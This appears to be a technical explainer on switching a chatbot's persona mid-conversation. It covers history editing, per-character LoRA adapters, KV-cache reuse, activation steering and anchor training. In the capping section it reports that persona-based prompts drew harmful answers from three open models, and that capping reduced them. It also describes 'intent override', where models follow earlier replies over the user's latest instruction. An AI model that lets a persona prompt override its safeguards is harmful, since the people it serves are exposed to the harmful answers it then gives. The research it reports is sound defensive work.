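The model can answer a new request without any history. Many follow-ups with specific feedback need only the user's earlier messages, since the model can write a new answer from the original request and the requested change. The old reply matters when the user refers to something in it without repeating it. In one chat, a user asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model can't identify which reference the user means.

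Even for follow-ups, Qwen's answers without the old replies won about 40% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2's won about 30%. But it is hard to predict when the old replies will help. The researchers trained a classifier to predict this from the user's message, the conversation and a few other features, but its predictions were only weakly related to the judge's preferences. An adaptive system that kept the old replies whenever the classifier predicted they would help could still retain over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of its tokens.

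Line 10 would be an easy case because it repeats its question in full and line 4 explains which loan the user means. The software could therefore replace lines 3, 5, 7 and 9 with placeholders and lose almost nothing. It should also remove "Captain" from line 6, or the notary may take it as his own title. But the placeholders would cause trouble if the user later asked, "What did you tell me to check on the boat?", because only line 5 contains the answer.

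Keeping only the latest exchange would be a bad choice at this point, although it worked well in the study. It would keep line 9, the most recent example of the pirate's voice, and delete line 4, which mentions the brother and the boat. Once the notary has answered, the same method would keep his reply instead and might help him stay in character.

### Mistakes that carry over

The same study found several cases that resemble role carry-over. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code that used a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a UMAP setting from its old reply into the new code, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out of the context.

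Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (about 14%), and at least once in 59 of 150 conversations. The most common kind was "intent override", in which the model follows a story, assumption or task structure from an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. A chatbot told to act as a notary would fit that description if it still recommended handshakes, as it did in its earlier replies.

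To check whether a long context alone caused the problem, the researchers replaced all the earlier model replies with unrelated text of the same length for 96 of the polluted replies. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the judge found no pollution in any of the new answers.

This shows that length alone wasn't enough to cause these errors. But the perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the model can't copy a setting from the UMAP code once that code is gone. The researchers also don't report how many of the 96 errors would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history.

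In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had not written the unrelated text. The model treated text in the position of its replies as its own, which supports the reason for relabelling.

The study shows that software can often remove a chatbot's old replies without making the next answer much worse. But none of the chats included a change of persona, and the judge didn't score a character's voice, so the study can't show how much better the chatbot would play its next character.

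### What should a summary leave out?

A one-sentence summary of line 7 might read, "The assistant said that relatives don't need a written agreement." The pirate's voice is gone, but her opinion is still there, and the summary attributes it to the assistant. The notary might repeat it in formal English. For a role switch, a better summary would be:

> The user's brother wants a loan to buy a boat. The user asked about a written agreement and non-payment. A fictional pirate advised checking the hull and relying on a handshake.

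The last sentence lets the notary respond to the earlier advice without treating it as his own. If the user won't need that advice, omitting that sentence would remove the last trace of the pirate.

Ordinary summarising tools are designed to let the same conversation continue, not to switch roles. Google's kit, for example, can summarise older messages automatically when a conversation reaches a set length. A summary might include "The assistant is playing Captain Barrow," which would be useful until the role changes. After a switch, the operator would need to tell the model that writes the summary that the role has ended.

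A summary can also be wrong or leave out a detail that matters later. If it omits the word "brother", the notary may write the agreement as though the borrower were a stranger.

### Letting the model choose

Software could use a model, rather than a fixed rule, to identify which earlier messages are still relevant, as Sinha and colleagues did in their benchmark of joined conversations. In the benchmark's persona chats, the user's persona changes when a new person takes over the user's side at a join, and the model has to detect the change. The model's own instruction, to be a helpful assistant, stays the same throughout.

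The benchmark helps show whether a model could manage its own history, but it doesn't measure whether a model can leave a role. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97 out of 1 at detecting joins in factual questions but 0.76 in persona chats, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.94 and 0.70. Changes of speaker in casual chat were harder to detect than changes of topic.

Detecting the change and dropping the old messages were also separate skills. GPT-4o mini had the best detection score of all ten models on persona chats, at 0.81, yet it kept at least one old message at every join. On factual questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 almost never kept an old message at a join, but it scored only 0.37 on detection. The researchers suggest having a model decide whether the subject has changed and ordinary software delete the history if it has. They haven't tested this.

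Deleting the whole history would be right for their joined conversations, but in the notary example line 10 changes only the role and keeps the subject, so the user's messages about the brother and the boat are still relevant. The benchmark doesn't score whether a model drops messages it should have kept, because the researchers had no reliable way to label them. For an explicit role switch, a simple rule that keeps what the user said about the loan and drops or relabels what the pirate said may be safer than a model's judgement.

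### Editing can break a conversation

Some recent Claude models make it harder to change the history. They return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block is tied to the system prompt, the tools and every message before it. If the developer changes any of these and then sends back a later block, the request can fail.

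Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, applies this rule to every account. On Claude Opus 5.5, the error is the default only for accounts created since August 31, 2026, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Developers can avoid the error by having the interface drop the affected blocks, but Claude then answers without that reasoning.

Losing the old reasoning after a role switch could even help, because it may include plans for how the pirate should talk, though nobody seems to have tested this. But the old reasoning could also contain useful work, such as a calculation of the brother's repayments.

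The safest time to edit is at the switch. The developer can delete the pirate's replies along with their thinking blocks, and from then on only add messages. The notary's new blocks will be tied to the edited history and stay valid as long as that history doesn't change. If the software later restores line 5 because the user asks about the boat, the notary's blocks will no longer match the history. Adding the pirate's advice as a new message would avoid this.

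Anthropic recommends adding a system message instead of editing, which avoids the error but keeps all the pirate's lines in the conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5, developers can partly solve this by asking for a summary of the whole conversation and sending it in place of the old messages. The thinking blocks in any turns they keep remain valid under certain conditions.

### A separate history for each character

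An application can avoid most of this editing by storing each character's conversation separately, so that neither character's replies appear in the other's context. Captain Barrow's history would end at line 9, and Edmund Hale's would begin at line 10. If the user later returned to Barrow, the pirate would continue from line 9 with her voice and the name of her ship intact.

Tools for building agents let developers filter the history, but usually not by default. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to its agent toolkit, a new agent receives the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter. The guide's ready-made example removes records of tool use, such as database searches, but would leave the pirate's replies in place. To remove those, the developer would have to write a filter that recognises them. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* treats filtered history as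 an advanced option.

Google's kit also passes on the full history by default. Its other setting gives the new agent only a prompt that the developer has prepared. The UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, lets developers filter messages to and from an agent. One built-in filter, described in UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, returns only an agent's last message to the shared conversation. If the pirate were that agent, line 9 would remain in the conversation.

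The usual default makes sense for customer service, where a refunds agent needs to know what the customer has already explained. With characters, though, even if a developer gives Hale his own agent and instructions, that agent still receives everything Barrow has said.

With fully separate histories, Hale wouldn't know about the brother or the boat. Lin describes a way around this in Google's kit, which stores one complete record and builds a new context from it for each request. For the notary, the software could select lines 4 and 8 and leave out the pirate's replies. If the user told Hale something that Barrow should know, the software would have to select lines for Barrow in the same way.

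In some stories, the user wants the new persona not to know what was said earlier. A detective, for example, shouldn't know what a suspect told the user in private. But a user who wants practical advice, such as help with a loan, would probably rather not explain the situation twice.

### Starting again

Users can drop the history without special software by opening a new conversation and writing, "You are Edmund Hale, a notary: formal, exact and careful about documents. My brother wants a loan to buy a boat. Should we put it in writing?" Answering this question requires nothing important from the old conversation, and the new context contains no pirate replies for the chatbot to imitate.

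Huang and colleagues found that all four models gave clearly worse answers when they saw only the new message and the user hadn't repeated the background in it. In a new chat, "Should we put the loan in writing?" would probably get a general answer that doesn't mention the boat or the family.

After a fresh start, the model may answer as its default assistant instead of the notary, and it has no earlier notary replies to help it keep his voice. Two or three sample lines from Hale would supply some examples without bringing back the pirate.

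Starting a new conversation may not remove the old replies, because some applications save past conversations in a long-term memory and search it when the user writes again. In Google's kit, a developer can set this search to run before every request and add the passages that best match the user's message. A question about putting a loan in writing closely matches line 7, so the notary's context could begin with the pirate's advice about handshakes.

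## Do per-character weights or activation steering give a cleaner switch?

Editing the history changes what the model reads. A developer who runs a model with downloadable weights can also change the network, either by training separate weights for each character or by adjusting the model's activations while it writes. These methods can strengthen the new notary persona, but they leave the pirate's replies in the context. Of the systems below, only Neeko seems to have been tested with one character replacing another.

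### How Neeko selects a character

Yu and colleagues built Neeko on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind of adapter. A neural network multiplies the vectors passing through it by large tables of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W*₀ as it is and trains two much thinner ones, *A* and *B*, which add a correction to its output:

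*h* = *W*₀*x* + (*α*/*r*)*BAx*

Here *x* is the input vector, *h* is the output, and *α* is a constant that scales the correction. The rank *r* is the number of rows in *A* and of columns in *B*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 4 its *A* and *B* together contain only 32,768. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes *B*.

Neeko divides *A* and *B* into blocks, one for each character. By default the total rank is 32 and each character gets 4, so there is room for eight characters. Julius Caesar might have columns 1 to 4 of *B* and rows 1 to 4 of *A*, and the next character would have 5 to 8. Training Caesar updates only his block, so it can't overwrite another character's.

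When the user asks for a character, a small trained layer called a gate selects the block to activate. The software has already turned each character's written profile into an embedding. It embeds the user's instruction too and finds the closest profile. The gate converts that profile's embedding into a weight for each block, and the software activates the block with the largest weight. The user doesn't have to name the character, since a request for the evil wizard in *Harry Potter* should be closest to the right profile.

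In Yu and colleagues' tests, the gate picked the correct block for every character it was trained on. Line 10 of the loan conversation could be harder, because it mentions both the pirate and the notary, so its embedding might be close to either profile. A wrong choice would be worse than a stray "Aye", since the chatbot would answer with the pirate's weights. Having the user choose the character from a menu would avoid the problem.

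### Adding a character, and what it costs

Neeko has two ways to add a character. Expansion trains a new block on the character's own scenes and freezes the existing ones. Fusion needs no training data. It uses the gate's weights to blend the existing blocks:

Δ*W*(new) = *w*₁*B*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*B*ₘ*A*ₘ

For Edmund Hale, the gate might give 0.7 to a lawyer, 0.2 to a scholar and 0.1 to the pirate. The gate's formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, so if the pirate were in the original cast, a notary made by fusion would contain a little of her before the conversation began.

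The researchers trained Neeko on eight characters and then added a ninth. GPT-3.5 rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Method for the new character | New training data | Speaking style | Average of seven ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neeko, expansion | Yes | 4.83 | 5.62 |
| Neeko, fusion | No | 4.27 | 5.57 |
| Prompting | No | 6.02 | 5.53 |
| Shared adapter, trained further | Yes | 4.46 | 5.48 |
| Retrieval | No | 5.86 | 5.40 |

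Neeko had the best averages, but prompting beat it on speaking style by more than a point. The prompted system's emojis may have inflated that rating. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that an adapter would capture Hale's manner better than a good description.

Neeko's clearest advantage is its small size. Storing a separate full model for each of eight characters takes 107.84 GB, or about 13.5 GB each. Neeko takes 13.55 GB because all its characters share one copy of the main weights. Training took 2.01 hours on a single processor, compared with 48.55 hours for the full models, and the two scored almost the same in ordinary role-play (5.61 and 5.62). The shared adapter was smaller and faster to train than Neeko, at 13.49 GB and 1.72 hours.

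Later systems reduce the preparation further. In its survey of the field, *PHASE-Tree* (2026) describes several that use a second network to generate an adapter directly from a character's profile or embedding. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) keeps a separate adapter for each persona, as Neeko does, and can also merge several adapters into one.

### New weights and old text

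Neeko receives the same conversation history as a prompted chatbot, so the pirate's four replies are still in the model's input after a switch. Hale's block changes how the model processes those replies and what it tends to write next.

Hale's training could even make the problem worse. Neeko trains each block on scenes from one character's life, where the model's earlier lines are normally that character's own. This teaches the model to continue in the voice it has used so far. The scenes don't include examples of Hale speaking after four replies from a pirate. A developer could add training conversations that start in another character's voice and end in Hale's, which would teach the block to reply as Hale whatever voice came before. Yu and colleagues don't report training on such conversations.

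Separate blocks seem to have helped only slightly. Neeko's Transfer score was barely higher than the shared adapter's. Neeko scored 3.17 for keeping up a role over a long conversation, compared with 3.05 for the shared adapter and 3.04 for prompting. This score rose to 4.01 when the researchers built Neeko on a different model, ChatGLM, so the choice of model mattered more than the separate blocks did.

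Changing adapters partway through a task can work when the adapters contain different skills. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), an agent learned from one 103-token example when to swap its own adapter, and it outperformed agents that kept a single adapter throughout. Task failure reveals when an agent is using the wrong skill, but the wrong voice can persist even when the answer is otherwise correct.

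### The cache after a change of adapter

A new adapter also creates a problem with the key-value cache. As *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains, an adapter can change the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. A key then comes from

*k* = (*W*ₖ + Δₖ)*x*

where Δₖ is the adapter's correction. If the software loads Hale's adapter at line 10, the cache for lines 1 to 9 still contains keys and values computed with the pirate's correction. The software can process those lines again with Hale's adapter, or it can save time by reusing the old cache and accepting a mismatch.

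Yu and colleagues don't discuss this choice, but Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, measured how much a mismatch hurts performance on ordinary tasks. Rajput trained two adapters for the very small model Qwen3-1.7B, one for arithmetic problems and one for questions about supplied documents. The model processed each prompt without an adapter until the last token, when the adapter took over.

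| Task | Adapter throughout | Adapter with the plain model's cache | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, about 655 tokens | 54.4 | 49.8 | 8.4 |
| Documents, 2,000 tokens | 69.4 | 62.8 | 42.7 |
| Documents, 8,000 tokens | 72.5 | 67.9 | 43.3 |

The adapters kept about 75% to 90% of their advantage over the plain model despite processing almost none of the prompt. The arithmetic figure is probably too high, because the plain model ran out of space on every problem. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since a second arithmetic adapter lost only 0.8 points. Still, the results suggest that new weights can have most of their effect while the model writes, even with an old cache.

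A role switch at line 10 is closest to another of Rajput's tests, in which the adapter took over at the start of the final question. Arithmetic accuracy fell from 53.0 to 49.2, although the margin of error around that drop just reached zero. In both tests the old cache came from a plain model. The pirate's cache would come from weights trained to sound like a pirate, so a mismatch between that cache and the new weights could add to the carry-over in a way that wouldn't show up in an accuracy score.

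For a short conversation, the safe choice is to rebuild the cache. With 8,000 tokens of context, Rajput's model took 486 milliseconds to produce its first token with a full rebuild and 30 with a ready cache. The loan conversation is a few hundred tokens long. The delay matters more for an application with long histories or thousands of users, and several recent systems try to avoid it:

- *Activated LoRA* (2025) switches an adapter on only after a trigger phrase, so the text before that point has the same keys and values as in the plain model. Other adapters can reuse that part of the cache but not the text an adapter wrote itself. The software would therefore still have to reprocess the pirate's replies.
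- *Macaron-V1* (2026) sends each request to one of several specialist adapters and reuses the cache only where the text they share is continuous. It scored 0.632 with reuse and 0.650 without, a difference within the margin of error.
- Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, avoid the mismatch altogether by restricting the adapter to the network's last block. The software stores the parts of each key and value that don't depend on the adapter's version and recalculates the rest. For one conversation of about 32,700 tokens, an update took 18 milliseconds instead of 919.

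LiveLoRA's method handles successive versions of one adapter and restricts that adapter to the final block, which could be a serious limitation for characters. The middle layers mattered most in the cache experiment with Nurse Reyes and Priya, so an adapter in only the final block may act too late in the network to produce a convincing notary. Huang's team did not measure how well such adapters learn any task.

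Even a perfect rebuild of the cache removes only the traces of the pirate's weights. The new cache would contain the pirate's lines as processed by Hale's weights, so the model could still copy "Bah! Paper be for landlubbers."

### Steering with a difference of means

The usual way to build a vector for activation steering is a difference of means. A researcher collects the model's activations on two sets of examples, averages each set and subtracts:

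*d* = mean of *a*(*x*) over the notary examples − mean of *a*(*x*) over the pirate examples

*h* ← *h* + *m*·*d*

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for example *x* at a chosen layer, *h* is the activation during a reply, and *m* is the steering strength. If each vector had only two numbers, and the notary examples averaged (3, 1) and the pirate examples (1, 2), *d* would be (2, −1). If the model's activation while answering line 10 were (1.2, 2.0), steering with *m* = 0.5 would move it to (2.2, 1.5), which is closer to the notary average.

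An application with many characters can store one average for each character. When the role changes, it can subtract the old character's average from the new character's, so it doesn't need a new set of examples for every possible switch.

The belief equation from section three implies that steering acts like a change in the model's prior. In the version with invented numbers, nine pirate replies left the notary persona's probability at 50%. Steering that added 2 to its log odds would raise that probability to 88%, and it would then take 25 pirate replies, rather than 9, to bring it down to 50%.

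The experiments behind the equation also show a limit to steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B both toward and away from personas such as the psychopath. When the context contained many examples of the persona, the model answered as that persona almost every time at every strength in the main range, even when steered away from it. At much higher strengths, the effect of steering became unpredictable. A long run of pirate replies might therefore overwhelm a steering vector as well as an instruction.

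Steering can leave traces in the cache too. According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), a change at one layer affects all the later layers and, through the cache, every later token. If the application had steered the model toward the pirate in lines 3 to 9, switching the steering off at line 10 would leave its effects in the stored keys and values. *KV Cache Steering* instead proposes editing the cache once, before the reply begins, which is similar to Beckmann and Butlin's edit to the stored Aura replies.

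### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen's team applied the difference-of-means idea to character traits in 2025. Their method, as Lu and colleagues describe it, turns a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts, into a direction called a persona vector. A developer can add this vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, or measure how far the activations point along it to detect when further training has shifted the model's character.

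A follow-up, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steered one layer and used GPT-4.1-mini to rate each trait from 0 to 100. It also recorded the model's actions, such as how much money the model gave away in a sharing game. For a role switch, recording actions would show whether the notary actually recommends a written agreement or only sounds as though he would.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) extended the method to 50 behaviours, including public figures. But a full character combines several traits. Hale, for example, is formal, exact and careful about documents. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), adding a vector for each trait can go wrong because the vectors interfere with one another. *VSPO* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how the researcher builds the vector.

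The choice of examples matters because a difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets. If all the pirate examples are about ships and all the notary examples are about contracts, the vector will push the model toward contracts as well as formality. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by taking about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The score of a simple mean-based vector fell by 46%, while the score of their own method fell by 12%. Their method compares the target concept with the average of many other concepts and keeps only the directions in which the target varies more than the others do.

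The paper also tested steering Qwen3-8B toward five concepts over 20 turns. The table shows the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, which adjusts several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Plain difference of means | 36% | 10% |

The plain vector failed mainly because the model fell into loops of repeated text. The new method ended ahead of the system prompt, which suggests that a good vector can resist drift. But the concept stayed the same for all 20 turns, so the history filled with replies that expressed it. After a role switch, the history would contain replies in the old role, which would work against the vector.

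### Steering agents back to their jobs

The closest test of steering toward an assigned role comes from teams of agents that write software together. One agent might write code while another reviews it, and an agent sometimes does another's job, as when the reviewer rewrites the code. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, built a steering vector for each job by comparing the model's activations on the same task with and without the job's instruction.

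They also trained a small detector for each job, which estimates from the activations the probability *p* that the agent is overstepping. The software then steers in proportion:

*h* ← *h* + *α*·*p*·*v*

Here *v* is the job's vector and *α* is the maximum strength. An agent doing its own job gets almost no steering, which limits side effects.

The researchers ran 1,200 software tasks with two combinations of agent system and model. The figures are the percentages of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped.

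| Method | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Job instructions only | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Added examples of good and bad behaviour | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| Check each reply and regenerate if needed | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Detector and steering | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Steering worked better than an adapter in both cases. The same design would suit a role switch. A trained detector would recognise pirate-like activations, and a steering vector would push the model toward the notary persona only when those activations appear.

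However, each agent in these tests kept one job throughout and was never told to stop doing an old one. Overstepping also concerns which task an agent performs, so a reviewer that stuck to reviewing would have passed whatever voice it used. No published test seems to have steered a model into a second character after several turns as the first.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used a related method to keep a model close to its default assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They then averaged each model's activations for every role it had played convincingly. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all those roles, so it is also a difference of means.

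Activation capping sets a minimum for the model's position along this axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v*·min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and *τ* is the minimum. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* to the activation, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing, whereas ordinary steering would shift the activation in both cases.

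The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded. Capping one layer did too little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and *τ* by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

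None of those tests measured whether a capped model could still play a harmless character well. In one conversation, capped Qwen agreed to play a broker who deals in inside information but steered the user toward legal alternatives. It kept the role but lost some of the character's views. Similarly, a capped model playing the pirate might still say "Arr" but then give sensible advice about contracts.

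Capping would affect the two directions of a switch differently. The notary is probably closer to the default assistant than the pirate is, so capping after line 10 should suppress the pirate more than the notary. In a switch from notary to pirate, capping would therefore hold back the new role. Lu and colleagues capped every token from the beginning of each conversation. If an application started capping only at line 10, the stored activations for the pirate's earlier replies would not change.

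For a role like Hale, steering away from the assistant might be useful. The researchers tested 50 roles close to the assistant, including a lawyer, and found that models tended to accept the role while still calling themselves AI. When steered slightly away from the assistant, the models were more likely to present themselves as human. Qwen, asked to be a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. But this steering doesn't move the model toward any particular character, and stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical speech, which could make the notary sound more like the pirate again.

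The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, which suggests that this position can change quickly. A formal question about a loan might therefore move the model toward the assistant without steering, though these figures give little indication of whether the reply will still use words like "Aye".

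### Training a model to rely less on old replies

A developer can train the model to be less influenced by outdated replies in general, instead of preparing each character separately. Wan and colleagues did this for agents with preference training. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its starting point is that a model often solves a problem when it gets all the facts at once but fails when they arrive over several messages.

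In the conversations studied, the user either added information a piece at a time or started with wrong information and then corrected it. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to the model's own earlier replies. The model's last answer resembled its previous one about equally often whether the conversation had been going well or badly, so the model didn't seem to copy selectively.

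For training, the researchers kept only conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with a single complete prompt. The reward for a final answer has two parts:

*R* = *R*ᵥ + *αR*ₛ

*R*ᵥ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *R*ₛ, the single-turn anchor, measures how probable the original model would find the same words if it had received all the user's information in one message. It is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 scores

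(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.76.

The weight *α* is small enough that a correct answer always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one. The table compares accuracy for two of the four small models after reinforcement learning with and without the anchor.

| Model and training | Maths, facts added | Maths, facts corrected | Code, facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 64% | 67% | 31% |
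| Correctness reward only | 80% | 84% | 34% |
| Correctness and anchor | 86% | 82% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 77% | 81% | 37% |
| Correctness reward only | 84% | 88% | 47% |
| Correctness and anchor | 90% | 90% | 55% |

Most of the gain in mathematics came from the correctness reward, and the anchor usually added a few points. The anchor had a larger effect on Qwen3-4B's code, although the training used only mathematics. After training, the models still built on their good earlier replies but copied the bad ones less. They summarised long conversations as well as before or better.

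The anchor is promising for role switches because it doesn't need an answer key. Training with the anchor alone did about as well as the full method. For line 10, the single message could be "You are Edmund Hale, a notary. My brother wants a loan to buy a boat. Should we put it in writing?" The training would then reward replies that the model would be likely to give in a new chat with no earlier pirate replies.

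But Chen and colleagues tested only reasoning, code, database and summary tasks, where an old reply does harm when it is wrong. The pirate's replies were right when she gave them and became outdated only at line 10. No test scored the model's voice, opinions or name, so a model could learn to recheck its arithmetic and still say "Aye".

The anchor, like Wan and colleagues' training, could also damage ordinary role-play. The single message leaves out the model's own replies, so the anchor would assign a low probability to *Gannet* as the name of the pirate's ship. A developer would need to mix in conversations with no persona switch and reward the model for remembering details from its earlier replies.

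### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access | Preparation for each character | Cost at the switch | Direct evidence on carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, as in Neeko | Weights | Training scenes, about 1,600 each in Neeko's data, or a blend of existing blocks | Rebuild the cache or accept a mismatch | Transfer scores, with a very small lead over one shared adapter |
| Steering vector | Activations | Sample replies and a search for the right layer and strength | A small calculation per token, and a rebuild if the old role was steered too | None |
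| Activation capping | Activations | None, but each model needs its own axis | A small calculation at several layers per token | None, and it favours the default assistant |
| Single-turn anchor training | Weights, during training | None | None | None |

Most people can't use any of the four methods, as the access column shows. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot, or builds on one through an ordinary text interface, can't load an adapter or change an activation, so they have to rely on instructions and edited history. Only the company that runs the model could offer these methods. This is also why the tests above used open models, most of them small.

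For a developer with access, the choice depends partly on whether the cast is fixed. A game with eight fixed characters can justify training an adapter for each. An application where users invent characters as they go would do better with a prompt, perhaps with a steering vector made from a few generated samples. Anchor training would suit both if someone showed that it works for voices.

A developer can also combine these methods with the edits from the previous section. At line 10, the software could load Hale's adapter, replace the pirate's replies with placeholders and then rebuild the cache. Changing adapters requires a rebuild anyway, so removing her words then needs no second rebuild and leaves less text to process.
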